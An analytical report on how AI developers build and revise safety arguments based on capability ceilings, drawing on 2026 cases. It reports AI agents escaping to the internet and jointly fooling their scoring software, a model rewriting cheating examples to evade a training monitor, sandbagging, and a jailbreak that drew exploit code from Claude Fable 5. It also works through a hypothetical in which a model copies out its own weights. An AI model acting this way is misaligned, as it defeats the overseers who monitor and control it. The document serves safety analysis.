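The claim held up for working attacks. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the same trend. Sceptics who had thought the two models were equal were comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview or using tests close to saturation.

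The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

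On this evidence, Anthropic had good reason to restrict the model, though it was only months ahead. A restricted release allows time for repairs, but the restriction effectively ends when a competitor or a model with public weights catches up.

In June Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters for hacking, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking filters, went to Glasswing partners, and Anthropic planned to let selected biologists use a version without the biology filters. Ordinary users still get most of the model's value. The safety argument for Fable 5 depends on its filters, while the argument for Mythos 5 depends on how well Anthropic chooses and monitors its partners.

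Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that one of Anthropic's limits on the model secretly reduced its usefulness for AI research, and that Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers accused it of sabotage. Besides misleading customers, a hidden limit would make outside testing unreliable, because evaluators who didn't know about it could have mistaken the effect of Anthropic's restriction for a limit on what the model could do in AI research.

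### When the argument fails after release

If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it, add filters, limit how much each person uses it, or close accounts. For example, on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

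The government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including a Chinese model with public weights, could do the same. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

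Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. The company's tests partly support that view, since they indicate that the jailbreak gave people only what weaker models already offer and so added little risk. But outsiders could not have known within three days that the technique went no further. Withdrawing a hosted model during the investigation is costly, but the developer can reverse it, and in this case the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks.

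The new filter also flags harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably safe, so that a small breach unlocks only harmless behaviour. This is a safety margin for safeguards instead of abilities. Anthropic is also drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them. An agreed scale would let a developer and a government decide in advance which findings justify withdrawal.

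Withdrawing a model disrupts anyone who depends on it and doesn't undo what people have already learned from it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. A developer that could check nationality might have kept the model running for some customers.

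Almost none of this is possible when a model's weights are downloadable. The developer can take down its own copy and change the licence for later versions. Its only other options are measures outside the model, such as warning the people who would have to defend against it.

Developers sometimes argue instead that a release adds little risk because similar help is already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that gave novices five hours with either Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. It involved no laboratory work, one result was extreme, and the findings were not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but a trial with so few participants can't rule out a substantial effect. A comparison with Kimi K3 could at most suggest that Beam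 adds little to what people can already get, which would be true even if both models were dangerous. If every developer compares its model with the latest one on the market, the risk can also grow steadily without any single release appearing to add much.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how companies can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. The table lists the duties most directly relevant to capability ceilings.

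| Subject | What the Code asks of signatories |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | Use state-of-the-art methods, guard against sandbagging, and at least match what realistic attackers could get from the model |
| Safety margin | Allow for tests that understate ability, for later improvements and for safeguards that fail |
| Expiry | State the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for release would no longer hold |
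| Reassessment | Update the report to the EU's AI Office when something seriously undermines that argument, and generally every six months for the company's most capable models |
| Unacceptable risk | Take suitable measures, which may include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model |

These duties are sensible, and several address problems that have invalidated real ceilings. For example, new tools and larger computing budgets can require an update. But the Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be, and each company chooses its own standard for acceptable risk, so a company could follow the procedure carefully and still accept a weak argument.

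Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), it can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to withdraw a model would work for a hosted service but would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

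California's law, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

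A failed ceiling is not necessarily a critical safety incident. The definition mostly covers cases where someone has already been harmed, although it also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer that found in a routine test that its model could help with a weapon might therefore not have to report this within 15 days. But it could not keep claiming that the model lacked this ability, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below the law's computing threshold, so the duty to publish a report for each new model may not apply to them.

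### Do outside findings change decisions?

Much of the evidence against ceilings comes from outside the companies, so it matters whether they act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and independent evaluators. Of 1,120 findings, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks. The study classed 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response that the company had linked to the finding.

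Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings for which the study found no response. They may fix a problem without announcing it, or fix it in the next model without saying who found it. The study counts only what outsiders can verify, so it is a better measure of how accountable companies are than of how much they change.

Individual cases show that outside work can change what developers do, particularly when evaluators are involved before release. METR's review of gpt-oss led OpenAI to do more biology testing, and Anthropic trained a new filter within three weeks of the order that followed Amazon's finding. But OpenAI had invited METR's review and limited its scope, and Anthropic could not offer its model again until the government agreed.

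Governments rarely apply that kind of pressure. The Belfer Center found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. It recommends formal rules on access, responses and follow-up checks, modelled on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. The EU Code partly does this by asking signatories to use independent evaluators in most cases, but the company still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

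## How should an argument be built so that it survives a failed ceiling?

A developer that waits for a ceiling to fail before deciding what to do will have to decide quickly and with incomplete information. It can prepare much of its response in advance by writing down what each ceiling depends on and what depends on that ceiling. The table does this for the ceiling on self-copying, with invented details.

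| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next six months, the model will copy its weights to an outside machine in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, given a command line, internet access, ten copies of itself and no human help |
| Evidence | Tests on a replica of the company's servers put the success rate below one in 10,000 (with the date, model version, scaffold and token budget) |
| Margin | Tenfold |
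| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if the margin falls below fivefold |
| Observations that would defeat it | Repeated success in the laboratory with any scaffold; a theft or near miss in real use; signs of sandbagging |
| Conclusions that depend on it | Agents may run overnight without supervision; the monitor need only read a sample of their work; a smaller model from the same family needs no tests of its own |

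The list of conclusions that depend on a ceiling is easy to neglect, because other teams may rely on the ceiling without telling the people who tested it. For example, Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on the model being unreliable at complex tasks.

A single error can also affect several models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that a technical error let scoring software see the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. Anthropic doesn't know how much this mattered, but it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets in its reasoning. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its discovery weakened the evidence about all three models.

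### Three kinds of defeater

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as evidence that a model has copied its weights when the claim was that it couldn't. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a token limit that ended the tests too early. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning. For instance, tests may correctly show that a model can't break into a server, but the developer has overlooked that it could use someone else's login.

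Some defeaters show that a claim is false, while others only leave it without support. Barrett and colleagues explain that in Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the affected claim and every claim above it unsupported. An unsupported ceiling may still be true, so the developer shouldn't announce that the model has the dangerous ability, but it also can't use the ceiling to justify running the model.

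Applied strictly, this rule would block almost every release, because someone can always think of another doubt. Barrett and colleagues let developers accept minor doubts as "residual". They suggest first investigating defeaters that are likely to be true, easy to check, or likely to force large changes. This is sensible, but a developer in a hurry could label an inconvenient doubt minor.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a partial remedy: recording the reasoning and assumptions behind each defeater, especially when someone dismisses it. Reviewers can then reopen the question if an assumption changes. If OpenAI's on-call staff had recorded what they assumed in June 2026 when they advised against stopping a hacking test, their colleagues could have checked those assumptions after the next break-in a week later. *Defeater Cards* also warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make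 an argument look better tested than it is.

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that others attack it, first within the company and then outside. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators review a "risk case" alongside the safety case, so that they consider arguments both for and against the AI system.

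### Dynamic safety cases

Even a well-tested argument goes out of date. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term "dynamic safety case" for a safety argument that engineers maintain throughout a system's life. Engineers attach measurements to particular claims and revise the argument when a measurement passes a set limit. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous systems, requires such measurements and calls them safety performance indicators. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, treats evidence from the field as the main source of revisions.

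AI developers also change their own systems far more often than most engineers do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that any new model version, tool or scaffold can invalidate old evidence, so each result needs a date and a link to the version tested. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety argument should finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change.

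For weight theft, useful indicators would include the model's score with the best available scaffold, the share of staged thefts that the monitor catches, and the number of blocked attempts to reach restricted systems. Blocked attempts can give early warning. For example, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service on 8 May 2026, 18 days before they first succeeded.

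Indicators also produce false alarms. If a developer checks ten indicators every week and each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about ten false alarms a year. Withdrawing the model each time would be intolerable, and staff would soon start ignoring the alarms. The first response should therefore be quick and easy, such as reading the logs, pausing the agents involved and repeating a test.

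When a ceiling fails, it would be safer to restrict the model first and revise the safety case afterwards. The example that Barrett and colleagues analyse allows one day to detect a new kind of attack, five days to revise the safety case and one day to take the model offline, which could leave a dangerous model running for most of a week. Detection may also take much longer than a day. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped its tests 12 days after its agents reached the internet, and it did not notice the unusual activity in its own systems until day 11.

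### Why a second layer may not help

Developers often defend a ceiling by pointing out that they have safeguards too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ceiling on weight theft is wrong, and that the safeguards fail 5% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

But the ceiling and the safeguards may both depend on the same estimate of the model's ability. If the model is better at hacking or hiding its plans than the tests showed, it may also be better at getting past the monitor. Suppose the safeguards fail half the time against a model that strong. The chance of both failures is then

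0.10 × 0.50 = 5%.

| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ceiling is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail if it is wrong | 5% | 50% |
| Risk before anyone knows whether it is wrong | 0.5% | 5% |
| Risk once the ceiling is known to be broken | 5% | 50% |

These figures are for a model that tries to steal its weights, so they leave out the chance that it would try.

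An average failure rate can hide this problem. If the safeguards never failed against a model below the ceiling and failed half the time against one above it, their average failure rate would be 5%, because 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. A developer that measured only this average could calculate a risk of 0.5% when the true figure was 5%.

Each layer therefore has to be assessed on the assumption that the ceiling has failed. This also changes which improvements look worthwhile. Better tests that halve the chance of the ceiling being wrong would reduce the overall risk from 5% to 2.5%, but the risk after a failure would still be 50%. Adding a safeguard that fails only one time in ten, even against the stronger model and after the other safeguards have failed, would reduce the overall risk to 0.5% and the risk after a ceiling failure to 5%.

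Anthropic's argument for Mythos Preview has a shared cause of this kind. One part assesses whether the model would attempt something harmful, and the other assesses whether monitoring and security would stop it. Both use tests of how well the model can act covertly. A model that hides its intentions better than those tests show could mislead the alignment assessment and evade the monitor.

SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed. In runs with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. That is still low, but Anthropic could not rule out every form of sandbagging on the test. Both parts of the argument have other evidence, so one bad test result would not undermine the whole argument.

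Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for weaknesses shared by seven methods of making AI systems behave well. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if their failures always coincided. Dung and Mai judged that very high or suddenly increased capability could defeat four of the seven methods, and that a fifth was unclear. Their analysis is theoretical and covers training methods rather than monitors or network controls. But the same jump in capability that breaks a ceiling may also defeat several of a developer's defences at once.

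### Cliff edges and stress tests

Nuclear engineers call it a "cliff-edge effect" when a small change in conditions, or a small error in an assumption, causes a large loss of safety. FANC, the Belgian nuclear regulator, gives two examples in its *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011). A dike protects a plant until the water rises just above it, and then a significant flood begins. Backup batteries keep equipment running during a power cut until they are empty.

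Capability ceilings can have cliff edges too. In the earlier example of a five-step attack with 100 attempts, doubling the success rate at each step from 20% to 40% raised the chance of a successful attack from 3% to 64%. Similarly, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning might catch nearly every theft while the model has to write out its plan, but very few once the model no longer needs to.

Other safeguards weaken gradually. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the servers that hold them are limited to sending out 20 gigabytes a day, so a full copy would take 50 days to leave. If the developer has underestimated the flow by a factor of two, it still has 25 days, about twice as long as OpenAI took to stop its tests in July. But the limit would fail all at once if the model could switch it off, so the developer would have to enforce it on equipment that the model can't control.

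After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, European regulators looked for cliff edges using stress tests, which ENSREG's *Nuclear safety stress tests* describes as targeted reassessments of nuclear plants' safety margins. The French regulator, ASN (2011), told operators to assume that they would lose each line of defence in turn, however unlikely that was. In the Belgian version, operators had to estimate how long a plant could last before fuel damage became unavoidable. They had to assume that heavy equipment could not reach the site for 72 hours, and that any cause that could plausibly affect several reactors on a site would affect all of them at once.

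The tests produced useful findings even where plants were in fairly good condition. In a 2011 progress report, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation said reviews had found no fundamental weaknesses but were yielding lessons about resilience and cliff edges. Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) objected that the tests ignored ageing and design faults. This warning applies to AI developers too, since a stress test can miss any failure its designers leave out.

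An AI developer could run a similar exercise by assuming that the ceiling has failed, then the monitor, then the limit on outgoing data. At each stage, it would estimate how long it would take to get the weights out and how long staff would need to notice and respond. Skilled people could play the part of a stronger model to test the safeguards against abilities the current model doesn't have yet.

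Anthropic did something similar with the monitor that looks for cheating during training. It had Mythos Preview rewrite examples of cheating to make them harder to detect. After one rewrite, the monitor still caught every type of cheating often enough to treat it as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 tries and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the types dropped below that level. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistic because it doesn't train models against this monitor. But in July, OpenAI's agents worked together on ways to fool their scoring software, so developers should also test monitors against agents that try repeatedly and share what they learn.

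### A worked argument about weight theft

Suppose a developer uses the ceiling in the first table to argue that its model's weights are safe. It also makes three other claims:

- an AI monitor would catch a theft in progress;
- the limit on outgoing data would give staff 50 days to respond;
- a stolen copy could not keep itself running for long.

Anthropic's argument for Mythos Preview has similar parts but relies less on a ceiling. Anthropic rates the security of the weights and its own monitoring as weak protections against self-copying, and relies more on the model's apparent lack of motive and the limited harm Anthropic expects a stolen copy to do. The argument still includes two claims about the model's ability, that it would probably reveal a theft in its reasoning and that running independently for long would be near or beyond its limits.

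### First event: the margin narrows

Three months after the original tests, and after several updates, new tests put the upper limit on the success rate at one in 2,500. That is still below the ceiling of one in 1,000, but the margin has fallen from tenfold to 2.5-fold. The upper limit quadrupled in three months, and at that pace it would reach one in 1,000 in about two more months, a month before the ceiling was due to expire, so the evidence no longer supports the original expiry date. Under the developer's own rule, a margin below fivefold means the ceiling has already expired, so the developer can no longer justify unsupervised overnight runs.

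The developer should repeat the tests with larger token budgets and with agents that can share their discoveries, because a 2.5-fold margin is small compared with past gains from elicitation. It should also test the monitor as if the ceiling had already failed. Meanwhile, the developer can keep most uses running but should supervise overnight runs and give agents no new tools or permissions. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supports acting at this stage because it asks companies to take measures when they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

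The developer now needs to test the smaller model, which it had excused from testing because of this ceiling, and any newer models whose arguments rely on the same result. It can test older and clearly weaker models later.

The restrictions may be unnecessary. The new figure is an upper limit, and it might have risen because the developer ran fewer tests rather than because the model improved. If so, more tests of the same version could restore the margin.

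### Second event: a new scaffold beats the ceiling in the laboratory

A month later, an internal team gives the model a better scaffold, and the model copies dummy weights out of the replica servers in four of 200 attempts. That is a 2% success rate, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%. Even the lower bound is about five times the ceiling.

Every conclusion that depends on the ceiling has lost its support, even if the original claim covered only certain tools and is still true. Staff will want to use the better scaffold, and agents might build something like it for themselves. The result is also an undermining defeater for any test that used the old scaffold, so other ceilings may have lost support too. The limit on outgoing data is unaffected if the developer enforces it separately, but it needs to be checked.

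The monitoring claim is now critical and has very little evidence. Even if the monitor caught all four thefts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 53%, because (1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of successful thefts, the developer would need 59 thefts and no misses. At a 2% success rate, that would take about 3,000 runs. Security staff could stage thefts to collect the cases faster, but people may not hide their actions in the same way as a model.

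While this goes on, the developer should keep the new scaffold out of everyday use and remove agents' access to any system that can reach the weights. Customers may be able to keep using the model if their copies cannot reach those systems. Hurried changes can create new risks. For instance, a new network rule might close one route and accidentally open another. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends weighing the risk of updating a system against the risk of leaving it alone. Removing access is usually the safer first step because it adds nothing new that might fail.

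The developer has to reopen the argument for every model it tested with the old scaffold, including older ones, because a better scaffold can make an old model outperform its successor, as happened on Anthropic's kernel task. The developer should start with the models that have the most access to its systems, even if they aren't the most capable.

### Third event: the model breaks the ceiling in the field

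Staff then discover that the model has sent part of its real weights to an outside machine. The theft shows that the weights are not safe, but it doesn't automatically refute a claim about the model's success rate. If the logs record only three attempts, a model with a success rate of one in 1,000 would have had just a 0.3% chance of succeeding, and the ceiling is almost certainly false. If they record 2,000 attempts, such a model would have had an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. The stated rate might then be right, but the developer badly underestimated how often the model would try.

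If the monitor raised no alarm, the monitoring claim has failed as well. The alignment assessment also loses support, because the model attempted something the developer had presumably judged unlikely. That leaves the limit on outgoing data and the claim that a stolen copy couldn't keep running. The developer shouldn't rely on the second, since it probably came from the same tests that underestimated the model's hacking ability.

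The developer should first cut all outgoing connections from the servers that hold the weights. Stopping the transfer matters more than finding out how it began, as long as staff preserve the logs. The developer should then stop all agents with similar access, cancel their logins, and try to have the outside machine shut down. Suspending the service for customers makes sense if the theft might have started from a customer's session, though it would not bring back a copy that has already left. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks companies to report the theft of weights, including by the model itself, to the EU's AI Office within five days, even if they only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model was involved.

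Before restarting the agents, the developer needs a new argument that would hold even if the model could break into the servers again. Fixing the flaw the model used would not be enough, because the agents might soon find another, as OpenAI's did in July. The developer has to test the remaining safeguards against the route the model took and variations on it, assuming the model uses its full ability.

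Many more models are affected this time. Every model on the same servers or under the same monitor needs a new argument, including weaker ones, because the route may have been easy once someone knew it. This follows the Belgian regulator's rule about reactors on one site. Models that the developer had judged safe by comparison with this one lose that justification. The Code also lists a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model as grounds for an update, so other companies may have to review their arguments too.

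### Keep ceilings, drop them or judge the overall risk?

Clymer and colleagues would keep explicit ceilings and move to safeguards as models become more capable. They would approve a system for a fixed period and have auditors withdraw approval if new evidence invalidates the argument. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case that expires in a similar way. This approach lets outsiders see what the developer promised and what would prove it wrong. The drawbacks are repeated testing and false alarms, and a developer may have to restrict a harmless model because it has no margin left. Replacement safeguards may also not be ready when the ceiling fails, particularly if progress is faster than expected.

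Another position is to stop relying on ceilings because, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, tests can't show everything a model might do. Anthropic comes close to this in its argument for Mythos Preview. It assumes that the model may be able to do everything the dangerous scenarios require, given enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to retry after failing. It relies only on limits to the model's secrecy and reliability, but those limits are ceilings too.

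Dropping ceilings altogether would cause a lot of needless restriction. If a ceiling has a 10% chance of being wrong, a developer that always acts as if it were wrong will impose unnecessary safeguards in nine cases out of ten. Small developers might be unable to afford those safeguards for models that pose little danger. Publishing weights would be almost impossible to justify, because the developer can't apply safeguards to downloaded copies.

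Whether a restriction is worth its cost depends heavily on the safeguards. Suppose that a restriction would remove the risk completely, and ignore for simplicity whether the model would try to cause harm. Restricting it is worthwhile if

chance the ceiling is wrong × chance the safeguards then fail × cost of the harm > cost of the restriction.

With the shared cause in the earlier example, the first two terms multiply to 5%, so the restriction is worthwhile if the harm would be more than 20 times as bad as the restriction. If the safeguards failed only 5% of the time against the stronger model, the harm would have to be more than 200 times as bad. Safeguards that still work after a ceiling fails therefore let a developer restrict its models less.

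A developer can also judge the overall risk without a pass-or-fail threshold, as Anthropic has done more since changing its policy. It called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". This approach avoids treating a model just below a threshold as safe and one just above it as dangerous. It also lets assessors adjust for weaknesses in the evidence. For example, Anthropic gave less weight to its good experience with earlier models because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. But the judgement is hard for outsiders to check, and it can drift as assessors get used to each new level of risk. A long list of partial protections can also look reassuring even when several of them could fail for the same reason.

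Explicit ceilings are still worth keeping because people can test them, and for weak models with large margins they may be enough. For stronger models, they are more useful as early warnings than as the main reason to believe a system is safe. The developer can then use an overall judgement to decide how to respond, provided it has stated beforehand which results would raise its estimate of the risk. In the worked example, the developer would decide before the tests to end unsupervised overnight runs if the margin is below fivefold. It will sometimes stop those runs unnecessarily, but supervising agents for a few weeks is far less harmful than losing the weights.
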